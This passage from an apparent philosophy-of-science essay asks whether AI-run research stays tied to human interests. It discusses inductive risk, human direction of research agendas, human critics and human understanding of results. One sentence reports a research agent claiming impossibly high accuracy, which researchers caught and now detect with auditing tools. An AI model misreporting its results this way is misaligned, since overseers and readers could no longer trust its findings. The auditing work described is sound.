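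Rudner answered an earlier form of this objection in his 1953 paper. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability, such as 0.82, has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.82. In the case of X, that figure assumes that the test wrongly flags 20% of useless compounds. If the true rate were 40%, the probability would be 0.69. At some point the laboratory decided that it had checked its test well enough, and how much checking is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. The laboratory could also give a probability for the error rate, but it would eventually have to accept some estimate without checking it further.

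Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* by showing how such decisions can get into the data before anyone calculates a probability. Her example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study in which toxicologists at the chemical company Dow fed dioxin to rats for two years and counted liver tumours. A pathologist reread the liver slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists reread them in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three readings gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists also disagreed among themselves and settled the doubtful slides by majority vote.

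A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, and regulators may then protect the public too little. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth cancer may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding which rats received which dose would normally help, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation. A regulator who received only a final probability would not know any of this.

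Douglas finds the same problem in the interpretation of the results. With about 50 rats at each dose, the study could not detect a 1% increase in cancer at the lowest dose, so it left open whether a safe dose exists. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose set permitted levels about 100 times higher than those in countries that didn't, such as the United States. More rats would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

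Douglas limits her claim in two ways. Values have no role in deciding whether evidence supports a hypothesis, and wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to accept it. The consequences of error also hardly matter when error is very unlikely or would have no effect outside the field, as in research on beams of atoms. Neither situation is common in drug testing or toxicology. Software that reads slides would also need a cut-off for doubtful growths, so automation would not remove the decision and might make it harder to notice.

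### An AI that knew what people value

The hardest objection to human direction is that, although values enter at every step, an AI that knew those values perfectly could choose the questions and weigh the possible errors better than any committee. Scientists and funders already make most of these choices with little input from the people affected, so the public would lose little if an AI made them instead.

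Kitcher's ideal makes the objection stronger. If an agenda only has to match the result of a conversation that nobody holds, then an AI that could predict the result would satisfy the ideal. Brown notices a related tension in Kitcher, who says he follows the philosopher John Dewey's account of democracy. Kitcher seems content with rule by an elite as long as it comes close to the ideal result, whereas Dewey would have preferred actual participation even if it led to a different result.

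Heidari and Mohseni accept the premise that an AI could know people's values, but argue that decisions about what science should pursue draw their authority from human deliberation, however well an AI could anticipate them. Similarly, they argue, even if an AI could predict the winner of an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They cite Kitcher for the idea that deliberation settles what is significant, but their argument requires people to actually deliberate, which puts them closer to Dewey.

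The analogy works well for elections. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a candidate will win by 54% to 46%. The 46% have a reason to accept the winner if the vote takes place, but much less reason if officials cancel the vote and go by the prediction. Decisions about how to spend public research money are similar, because they bind people who disagree with them.

The analogy works less well where nobody votes. If a private foundation replaced its board with the AI, no citizen would lose a vote. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the shortcomings of current practice are a reason to include more people. But including them takes time. Suppose the AI would fund a sleeping-sickness drug today and a citizens' assembly would make the same decision in two years. Patients would die in the meantime, and the analogy doesn't show how many deaths the assembly's authority is worth. Heidari and Mohseni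 admit that human direction can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. They would let an emergency suspend their requirement that people understand the research, but not their requirement that people direct it.

A better reply starts from their remark that values are not fixed facts to be discovered. Kitcher's deliberators change their minds as they hear from one another, so the result could depend on who speaks first and which options are offered. There may be no single decision that people would reach. An AI that could predict every version of the conversation would still have to choose which version counts, and more prediction can't settle that. But if every fair version ended the same way, as it probably would have for eflornithine, the AI could be right about what people would decide.

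Heidari and Mohseni also value human direction as an independent check on the AI. This doesn't answer the objection as stated, which assumes a perfect AI, but it matters a great deal for any real system, because the obvious way to find out whether an AI knows what people value is to ask people.

The view requires fairly little of people. They should set the standards for judging an AI's proposals, adopt proposals only for reasons they can state, keep real authority to refuse, and overrule the AI openly. They can delegate many routine choices. An AI could therefore draft an entire research agenda, and if its proposals were very good, people might rarely refuse one. The same requirements apply to judging the costs of error. An AI could propose that wrongly accepting X is nine times as bad as missing it, and give good reasons. Patients might still answer that it is 30 times as bad, which raises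 the threshold to 0.97, and X would then need a third test.

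## The view that findings need human critics

Several sociologists and philosophers think that a result becomes scientific knowledge only by surviving two kinds of criticism. Some critics dispute the measurements. Others accept every measurement but still criticise the finding, as patients do when they tell a laboratory that wrongly accepting compound X would be 30 times as bad as missing it. On this view, a result that a robot measures overnight is a candidate for knowledge, and somebody still needs to try to find fault with it.

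John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people are fallible, so they can't be sure their beliefs are justified unless others are free to dispute them. Popper's cycle of guesses and tests supports the experimental view, but he also counted scientists' criticism of one another's theories as part of the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Popper wanted criticism to eliminate false theories, while Mill thought it could also improve theories.

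### Merton's norms and Polanyi's neighbourhoods

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists feel bound to follow. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever its source. By "communism" he meant that findings belong to everyone and scientists must publish them. Disinterestedness keeps them from bending results to suit themselves. Organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgement on a claim until they have examined it against evidence and logic.

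Merton thought fraud was almost absent from science, but he saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. He thought they behaved well because fellow experts could check their results, which made cheating risky.

No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, so it isn't obvious who can do all this checking. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) answered that scientists can usually judge work in the fields next to their own. A biochemist can assess some cell biology, and a cell biologist can assess some physiology. These overlaps form chains that spread similar standards from astronomy to medicine. Authority in science therefore lies "between scientists, not above them".

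According to Polanyi, scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the wider theory and the interest of the subject. He wrote that physics makes up for its dull subject matter with accuracy and broad theories, while biology makes up for its lack of accuracy with the interest of living things. The standards of plausibility and value push scientists to conform, while the credit for originality encourages them to dissent.

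Polanyi's example of plausibility is a problem for anyone who trusts experiment alone. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms releasing up to 100 electron volts when they hit a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none of them believed it or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi later offered a possible explanation of the readings and concluded that physicists had missed nothing by ignoring them. A closed loop would also have rejected the result if it had started with a low enough probability for the claim, but that probability would have had to come from somewhere, and here it came from the shared judgement of physicists.

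Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and can suppress good unorthodox work for a time, but he thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks. The critics he describes judge what a finding is worth to science, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping that critics tie science to human interests. Polanyi called the aim of steering science towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical". These critics would score a drug for sleeping sickness poorly on originality if it worked by a familiar mechanism.

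### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino wants a wider range of critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her argument begins with a gap between data and hypotheses. The Dow study of dioxin counted tumours in rats, but regulators wanted to know about cancer in people. To draw conclusions about people from the rat data, they needed background assumptions, for example about whether a safe dose exists. Some such assumptions have no evidence behind them, and people who all share an assumption are unlikely to notice it. Longino concludes that the only protection against arbitrary preferences in these assumptions is criticism from others, including people in other communities.

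Not all criticism will do. She sets four conditions for a community whose criticism makes its findings objective:

- It provides recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Its members take up criticism, so that over time their beliefs change in response to it.
- Its standards are public, so critics can appeal to them.
- Its members have "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Any perspective can contribute at first, but people can lose their standing by refusing to engage with criticism.

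Rolin (2021), in *Science, Values, and Democracy*, quotes Longino's further claim that effective criticism needs a diversity of perspectives. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity in Longino's sense comes down to agreement about local standards, so her reason for wanting diversity is political. The objection has some force, because a community could meet all four of Longino's conditions, which concern how people argue, and still agree on something that doesn't fit the world. Experiments are therefore at least as necessary as the criticism Longino calls for.

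### What a failed test leaves open

People who hold this view also doubt that experiments can work without critics. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, pointed out that a hypothesis makes predictions only together with background assumptions, such as that the reagents are fresh. If a prediction fails, the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which. Philosophers call this the *Duhem problem*.

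Suppose two laboratories each give compound X a 90% chance of working. Their test flags every compound that works and no others, unless it is broken, in which case it flags nothing. The first laboratory is 99% sure that its test isn't broken, and the second is only 60% sure. Each runs the test once and gets a negative result. The first should now be about 92% sure that X doesn't work, because 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.92. The second should be only about 22% sure, because 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.22, and should suspect its test. So the same result leads the first laboratory to abandon X and the second to order new reagents.

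Usually a sensible colleague would tell them both to run the test on a compound already known to work. Something similar rescued the Gemini chemistry project. Most of its 384 experiments failed, which could have meant that the AI's proposed reaction was impossible, but chemists traced the trouble to two incompatible ingredients. So further experiments can solve a Duhem problem if someone suspects the right assumption and has a reliable way to check it. There may be no such check at the edge of what instruments can detect.

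### Weber's bar and the experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute of this kind in *Changing Order* (1985). Einstein's theory of gravity predicts waves so weak that they are very hard to measure. Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar that should vibrate when a wave passed. Crystals turned the vibration into an electrical signal, and a vacuum and a stack of lead and rubber shielded the bar from other disturbances. In 1969 he claimed to be detecting about seven signals a day.

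Other physicists were sceptical, because sources producing that much radiation would soon have burned up the universe. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's chapter, reports that six other experiments looked for the waves and found none. But Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

If strong waves were reaching the Earth, Weber's detector was good and the other six were bad, and if not, his was the bad one. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were there, but they needed to know whether the waves were there to find out which detectors were good. Collins calls this circle the *experimenters' regress*. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress*, summarizes it as the view that a correct outcome is one obtained with good apparatus, and good apparatus is apparatus that gives the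 correct outcome.

The circle doesn't arise when everyone agrees on what counts as success. Collins also studied scientists who struggled to build a type of laser, but a working one could vaporise concrete, so nobody had to argue about whether a given laser worked.

In interviews from 1972 to 1975, physicists gave Collins many reasons for trusting one gravitational-wave experiment over another, including the experimenter's honesty, record of failures, nationality, university's prestige, and whether the experimenter worked in industry. One group published an especially forceful paper against Weber because, its members said, an ordinary report of finding nothing would have "sunk without trace". Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter and that the community closed the debate by other means. By 1975 most physicists had decided that Weber was wrong. Physicists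 first detected gravitational waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments.

### Franklin's reply

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), the physicist Allan Franklin answers that experimenters have good ways to check an instrument before they trust it on something new. For example, a new spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths of light a substance gives off, should reproduce the known pattern for hydrogen. Different instruments should also agree. An ordinary microscope and an electron microscope work in different ways, so it would be a strange coincidence if both produced the same false pattern of dots in a cell.

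Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. Some sent electrostatic pulses of known strength into their bars and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. Their detectors turned out to be at least as sensitive as his. According to Nautilus, critics also objected that Weber had claimed coincidences between signals in data taken four hours apart.

Collins replies that calibration only works if people accept that the substitute signal resembles the real one. One physicist objected that an electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. Weber suggested that the real pulses might be longer than expected, in which case his method of analysing the signals would be better. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the electrostatic test, though he denies claiming that the critics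 were irrational or that replication is impossible.

Franklin's side of this exchange seems stronger. As Feiten points out, the use of non-scientific reasons doesn't show that scientific ones were missing. Weber could have prolonged the argument by refusing the calibration, but he would also have needed to explain why his critics' bars could detect the pulses well without this being evidence about their ability to detect waves. Franklin adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the case is atypical, because in most experiments nobody doubts the substitute signal. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* finds that the regress argument fails even at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists can't fully separate calibration from measurement.

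Still, Weber didn't calibrate with pulses until others pressed him to. The checks that broke the circle were experiments, but critics proposed them and insisted on them. This supports a modest version of the view, that experiments need critics to direct them at weak points. It doesn't show that the critics have to be people, since a program could also inject a pulse or rerun someone else's analysis.

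### Must the critics be human?

Merton's universalism seems to support letting AI act as a critic. If scientists should judge claims regardless of their source, they should judge objections the same way, including those raised by a machine.

AI critics could also far outnumber human ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that scientists rarely try to replicate results and that contradicted findings persist in the literature. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between a vaccine and autism stood for 12 years before others debunked it. Such weak checking undercuts Merton's explanation of honesty, because reputation deters cheating only if somebody is likely to notice. If an undetected false claim brings a gain of 1 and exposure a loss of 10, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of being caught is below one in 11. Cheap automated checks could raise that chance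 considerably. According to Undark, Nihar Shah's team caught one research agent reporting impossibly high accuracy and has written an algorithm to flag cherry-picked datasets and selective reporting. Shah also wants journals to audit the logs and code of AI-run research.

AI critics may also have different blind spots from human critics. Studies of human reviewers have found bias by gender, language, nationality and prestige, and reviewers often disagree about the same paper. How well AI reviewers do in practice is an empirical question, but they could be useful without being better than people, as long as they made different mistakes.

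The case against relying on AI critics alone is that they may make the same mistakes. If each AI critic misses 40% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, five critics together will miss only about 1%. But if their shared training makes 30% of flaws invisible to all of them, any number of AI critics will still miss at least 30%. Adding one human reviewer who also misses 40% of flaws, but independently of the AIs, would cut the total to about 12%. By the same arithmetic, adding an AI would help a panel of people who all trained in the same few departments. The position paper that found 12 leading models converging on similar hypotheses gives some reason to suspect shared blind spots, though it doesn't prove they exist.

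Critics who communicate too freely may also be more likely to agree on a wrong theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kevin Zollman's network models, in which communities where everyone shares results sometimes settle permanently on the wrong theory, while sparsely connected communities take longer but are more often right. Copies of one AI model with a shared memory would resemble the first kind of community. Later modellers found that the effect vanishes in larger communities or when one theory is clearly better, so the danger is probably greatest when the evidence is weak.

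A human reviewer who approves bad work can lose the respect of colleagues in a way that an AI can't. The AI's developer can lose customers, but a developer whose AI scientist wrote the paper and whose AI reviewer approved it has a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. Someone has to be accountable for the result, and the philosophers Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla have shown that accountability is already hard to establish when many human specialists, each using methods opaque to the others, produce one finding.

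The last point against AI critics is that they have no stake in the outcome. Having no stake partly helps, because a reviewer with no rivals has less reason to reject a paper unfairly. But people often notice a bad assumption because they would suffer from it. If an automated laboratory counts a new drug as effective when it kills the sleeping-sickness parasite, a patient who has had 35 days of painful melarsoprol injections will ask how doctors would give the new drug.

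Two writers go further and argue that science is a social practice that AI systems can't carry out. David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Undark that a predictive model captures only a small part of that practice, which includes a history of who gets to do science and whose questions have gone unanswered. Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, describes science as "a distinctly social enterprise", in which people produce knowledge through skilled practice, debate and standards informed by social and political values. She says replacing scientists would turn science into a caricature of itself.

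Buccella argues in part that AI models depend on their designers to tell them about the world. This is less true of a closed-loop system, which takes its own measurements, although people still decide what it can measure. The social nature of science also doesn't by itself rule out machines taking part. Under Longino's conditions, an AI critic could earn standing by answering objections and changing its conclusions when it is wrong. A system that concedes a mistake and repeats it the next day wouldn't qualify, but its operators might fix that by storing corrections.

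Buccella's stronger claim is that science gets its authority from shared human goals and experiences. If so, an AI critic could make a finding more accurate without giving anybody a reason to accept the values built into the finding. The AI could also raise the patient's objection about injections, perhaps before any patient did. But the company running the laboratory could switch the AI off, whereas the campaigners who wanted eflornithine back could keep embarrassing the drug's owner until it agreed to a donation.

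## The view that people must understand the results

The campaigners who pressed eflornithine's owner into donating it needed to know only that the drug worked and that the one doctors were using instead killed some patients, not how either drug acts in the body.

Some philosophers and scientists think this kind of knowledge can't keep science as a whole tied to human interests. In their view, a result belongs to humanity only if people understand it. Without that understanding, people could use science but would struggle to tell when it was misleading them.

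### Being told and grasping

Suppose a reliable friend reports that a 10-metre flagpole is casting a shadow 17.3 metres long. The listener knows the length of the shadow, but may have no idea what will happen to it as the sun climbs. Someone who understands the shadow can say that it will shrink, and that it will be 10 metres long when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Heidari and Mohseni take this distinction between knowledge and understanding from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. People can get knowledge from testimony, but they have to grasp things for themselves. Dellsén points out in *Scientific Progress* that a person could know the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and still not see how these determine the shadow's length.

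Grasping takes skill as well as a good theory. According to de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that fits the evidence, doesn't contradict itself and is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible if its users can work with it. One sign of this is that they can see its typical consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is roughly

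T ≈ 2π√(L/g)

where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. Anyone at home with this formula can see at once that a longer pendulum swings more slowly, that any pendulum would swing more slowly on the Moon, and that a heavier weight makes no difference. The test suits physics best, and de Regt and colleagues expect other fields to need other tests.

The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that science aims to help limited human minds understand the world. Scientists therefore use theories they know to be partly false, such as the model of a gas that ignores collisions between molecules, because the simplification makes the important features easier to see. An AI system with a far larger memory would have less reason to simplify, so people might be unable to follow its best theory.

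### What counts as progress

Whether correct but unexplained results are an achievement depends on what counts as scientific progress. The philosopher Alexander Bird says science progresses when knowledge accumulates. Dellsén says it progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world.

Dellsén's strongest example is Einstein's 1905 paper on particles suspended in a liquid. Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, the particles should jitter visibly under a microscope. He didn't have enough information to say whether this was the jitter that botanists and physicists already called Brownian motion, and many physicists still doubted that molecules existed. So arguably Einstein knew neither that the theory was true nor that the phenomenon was real, yet explaining the phenomenon by the theory was a great advance. In the opposite case, a team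 gains a great deal of knowledge by measuring and classifying billions of grains of sand on a beach, but even Bird, whose example this is, grants that it adds little to progress.

Park (2017), in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?*, argues that these criticisms of Bird fail. He also objects to Dellsén's idea that a scientist can understand something through a theory without believing it. Even if Park is right, the sand example still shows that counting true results is a poor way to measure what science has achieved.

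Dellsén gives less support than one might expect to people who worry about AI, because he counts reliable prediction as partial understanding. His example is someone who can forecast storms from a barometer but can't explain them. By that standard, chemists who could reliably predict yields with an opaque AI model might understand their reactions a little. But in his later version of the account, *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén says that progress consists in public information that enables relevant members of society to understand more, so a company that published none of its AI's discoveries would have made no scientific progress.

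### Science when AI is better at it

Heidari and Mohseni have developed the most complete version of this view. They imagine an oracle that answers any scientific question correctly but never explains why. They write that people should use its vaccines, but that nobody could explain why the vaccines work or continue the research if the oracle went away.

They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but leave open whether it shares human values. They make this assumption because an argument that relied on the flaws of current AI would fail as the models improved. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding", in the service of human ends. They call the understanding "collective" because members of the community share it out, so nobody has to grasp everything. They call it "durable"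 because each generation passes the ability to understand to the next.

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions. *Comprehension* is the ability to explain a claim and its assumptions, methods and limits. *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary. *Capability retention* is the community's ability to keep doing the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system. In the Chan–Lam project, chemists repeated the reaction by hand, so they could check it and do it without the robots, but they couldn't explain why the additive helped. Heidari and Mohseni expect it to be more common for people to follow an AI's explanation but lose the ability to challenge it or to work without the AI.

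They give three reasons for caring:

- Understanding is valuable in itself, over and above the knowledge it brings.
- It lets a community anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of AI systems. An AI that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate in new areas, and may not pursue human ends, so people need a check that doesn't rest wholly on the AI.
- A society governs itself only if it can decide together what to pursue, and people can't contest what they don't understand.

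The first reason will persuade people who enjoy understanding things, but it matters little to a patient who wants a cure. The second most strongly ties science to the interests of people who will never read a paper. It also depends most on the state of AI, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that it would be weaker if people could verify that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims.

### The test for handing over a task

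They derive a two-part test from this principle. Under the first part, researchers may hand a task to AI only if people in the field could still understand, defend and dispute the results on their own, and would keep the skills needed to do so. The second part is *human direction*. The table gives the resulting defaults for the main phases of research, which fields can adapt.

| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
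|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Propose questions and hypotheses | A named researcher answers for each choice and can reject the AI's proposals |
| Choosing methods | Suggest and criticise methods | Researchers adopt only methods they understand |
| Carrying out the study | Whatever leaves the understanding with people | Beginners do the work themselves until they are competent |
| Checking | Reproduce results, test code, fix errors | Researchers understand any fix that changes a result |
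| Interpreting | Offer alternative readings | Researchers make the final judgement, preferably after forming their own view |
| Writing | Elaborate and polish a worked-out argument | Authors can defend every claim the AI adds |
| Reviewing | Check statistics, code and references | A named reviewer grasps and assesses the central argument |

The third row shows how the test works. In a systematic review, which gathers existing studies and combines their findings, most of the understanding comes from combining them, so AI can do the searching and screening. In ethnography, a researcher lives among the people under study and the relationship with them is the method, so replacing the researcher would change the research.

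Nobody can see whether a scientist formed an interpretation before asking a chatbot. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want institutions to worry less about whether researchers used AI and to test whether they can defend their work without it, in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. They disclose that the wording of their paper's two-part test began as a suggestion from Anthropic's Claude, and that Claude drafted several sections from their points. By their standard, this is acceptable if they can defend the paper without AI.

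### Keeping track of what nobody can explain

The test governs how researchers produce their own work. It can't stop AI systems, inside or outside universities, from producing correct results faster than people can study them. Heidari and Mohseni therefore separate a *verified finding*, whose correctness somebody has checked by accepted methods, from an *understood finding*, which people can also explain, defend and contest. They propose four rules for managing the gap:

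- A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- Funders pay for the work of turning verified findings into understood ones, and institutions give credit for it.
- That work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people should pursue.

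Suppose AI adds 1,000 verified findings a year to a field whose members can work through 100. After five years, people can explain 500 of the 5,000 findings, or 10%. Choosing those 500 well is very important because a few findings usually support many of the others. The labels also let people in the field see this share and decide whether to accept that much dependence on AI.

In an emergency, when a faster result would save many lives, researchers may make an exception, hand even investigation and interpretation to AI, and work to understand the results later. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically whether to allow it, and researchers must disclose the exception and give priority to explaining the results. Humans must still direct the research throughout.

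### Lives that faster research might save

The most serious objection to this view is that understanding takes time and money that could go into cures. Heidari and Mohseni reply first that their rules don't delay the use of a treatment. Doctors can prescribe a drug that has passed its trials, as they already do with some medicines nobody fully understands, and researchers can explain how it works afterwards. They add that people who use things nobody understands lose the ability to foresee and correct the consequences, and that humanity's survival could one day depend on being able to rebuild the systems it relies on. They make an exception for real emergencies.

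They admit that these replies leave some of the cost in place. Suppose a funder has £300 million, finding a drug costs £10 million and explaining it costs another £5 million. The funder can find 30 drugs and explain none, or find 20 and explain them all. The second policy would produce as many drugs only if understanding each drug halved the cost of finding the next. That could happen today, when chemists can still rescue a failed project by spotting two incompatible ingredients. It is much less likely if, as Heidari and Mohseni assume, AI is better than people at every core task.

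Their own priority rule is a better answer. If the funder explains only the fifth of its drugs whose failure would do the most harm, it can find about 27 drugs. Losing three drugs to keep a check on the riskiest ones is reasonable, though the patients who needed those three might disagree. The emergency exception helps less, because a democratic decision also takes time.

### Experts nobody else can check

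One objection to this view is that scientists already accept most of what they know on trust, so relying on an AI may be nothing new. A biologist who uses a statistical method or a particle physicist's result usually can't verify it. Heidari and Mohseni trace the objection to the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote about such dependence in 1985.

They reply that a human expert's understanding still exists in the community, where others can question it. If nobody understands an AI's output, the whole community lacks that understanding. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, presents a similar problem. According to the usual account, scientists who can't check one another's work need to trust one another, and trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. When an AI system is completely opaque, no such agent understands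 what the system has done.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, disagrees. He argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, without trusting it in Koskinen's sense, so long as trustworthy researchers have tested its reliability well. *Living with Uncertainty* replies to Koskinen that developers can answer for opaque systems, and that research done entirely by people never removes all uncertainty either. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) goes further, arguing that AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge. It draws on Bird's view that knowledge needn't be held by any individual.

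Ortmann seems right about AlphaFold2 and similar cases. But he requires tests of reliability for a given context, and research often moves outside the tested context. A system might answer 99% of 10,000 questions about known virus families correctly, yet that score would be little evidence that its answer about a virus from an unknown family was right. People who understood how viruses infect cells could at least ask whether the answer made sense. So the objection succeeds for routine predictions that people keep checking, and is much weaker at the limits of what anyone has tested.

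### AI systems as colleagues

If understanding can be collective, the collective might include machines. Jimenez and colleagues want institutions to govern AI as an "epistemic actor", a participant in producing knowledge, and such a participant might hold part of the community's understanding.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that even if an AI understood a result, that would not be human understanding, which is the aim they defend. This reply alone is close to being true by definition, but behind it is the argument that a society can't govern its own affairs with understanding that only a machine has. They accept that communities decide who counts as a member and have changed who qualifies before. For now, though, AI systems can't answer for their claims as a colleague can.

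The objection matters less than whether the AI can teach. People understand a result if the AI can explain it well enough for them to defend and contest it themselves, whatever the AI's status. Calling the AI a colleague doesn't help people who need to know whether to believe a result it can't explain this way.

### Skills that science has already lost

Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Science has coped, so the demand for understanding may just be nostalgia for older methods. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, recall that two decades ago some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied on simulations as not doing real theory. Astronomers now accept simulations, and Ting and colleagues think large AI models could gain acceptance in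 the same way. They recommend aiming for "pragmatic understanding", which is the ability, in varying degrees, to use knowledge, tools and standards reliably for scientific aims.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that methods change. They say that when scientists gave up a skill in the past, it usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and statisticians. AI can take over a skill without anyone else acquiring it. Earlier tools automated single steps, while AI can do the whole research cycle, including the checking that would reveal its mistakes.

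The astronomers' example fits this answer well. De Regt and colleagues describe a simulation of a black hole tearing a star apart, in which the debris forms a bubble whose surface is at the right temperature to emit the ultraviolet and visible light that telescopes detect. Astronomers understand the signal because they can trace it back through the simulation to its starting assumptions. If a model produced the same light curve but nobody could trace it back in this way, the model would predict the signal without explaining it.

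The loss of judgement is harder to notice. Ting and colleagues warn that astronomers who hand problem-solving to AI but still choose the problems may lose the expertise they need to choose well. Jimenez and colleagues, who favour building AI scientists, fear that relying on AI could also make researchers less patient with uncertainty. They cite economic work on "knowledge collapse", in which AI weakens people's incentive to learn things for themselves until society lacks the knowledge it needs for deeper advances.

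### Feeling that one understands

The label "understood" is only useful if people know when they understand something, and they often don't. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) gives the warning about this that most later writers cite. It describes four roles that scientists imagine for AI: an Oracle that digests the literature, a Surrogate that stands in for data or human participants, a Quant that analyses data too large for people, and an Arbiter that judges papers. Scientists who trust AI in these roles risk three illusions. They may think they understand something more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may think the tools have no point of view, when they reflect the views of their developers and training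 data.

These illusions would hide the growth of scientific monocultures, in which a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest. Messeri and Crockett don't expect better models to solve the problem. A more convincing assistant could make it worse, because scientists would question it less.

Their article is an argument rather than an experiment, though some of its psychology was already well established. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people feel sure they know how a zip or a bicycle works until somebody asks for a detailed explanation. It also reports that when Chromik and colleagues gave people explanations of an AI system's behaviour, the participants felt they understood the system but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

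Research since 2024 supports parts of the warning. Hao and colleagues reported in Nature in 2026 that AI tools are associated with greater impact for individual scientists and a narrower range of topics for science as a whole. This finding fits the worry about monocultures, but doesn't show what the scientists believed about their own coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) connects the warning to what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and let it override their own judgement. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes how this might happen in a laboratory. A researcher offers a tentative premise, the AI elaborates on it, and the researcher then uses the elaboration in the next prompt as if it were established. The paper's evidence for such loops comes from social settings, so how often they occur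 in research is still unclear.

Some researchers already take precautions when AI writes their papers. AI wrote all but one section of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper about a method for training AI models. The researchers wrote the remaining section themselves, citing Messeri and Crockett and explaining that they had inspected the theorem statements, proof steps and experimental logs by hand. They also told the AI to weaken or remove claims that rested on incomplete evidence.

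Careful individuals may not be enough to ensure that people understand the results. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that an institution can accept a finished text as an interpretive achievement even when everyone involved knows that a model merely predicted the words. A journal could similarly treat a result as understood because the paper contains a section headed "Mechanism".

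The experiments on zips and AI explanations suggest a remedy for the first of Messeri and Crockett's illusions. Before a result is labelled "understood", somebody could ask the researchers what would happen if one condition changed, and then test their answer. Answering correctly takes much the same ability as seeing that a pendulum would slow down on the Moon. This test doesn't correct the illusion of having explored everything, because a chemist could correctly predict the behaviour of every compound in a library and still not know which compounds the AI left out.

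## The view that science serves people because it needs scientists

On this view, ordinary people's interests have had some weight in research because science has depended on scientists. A government that wanted a bomb or a company that wanted a drug had to hire people who could make one, and those people had consciences, illnesses and families. People can decide to keep choosing the questions, criticising the findings and learning to explain them, but nobody ever had to decide that science should need scientists. AI could end that dependence without anyone meaning to.

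### Explicit and implicit alignment

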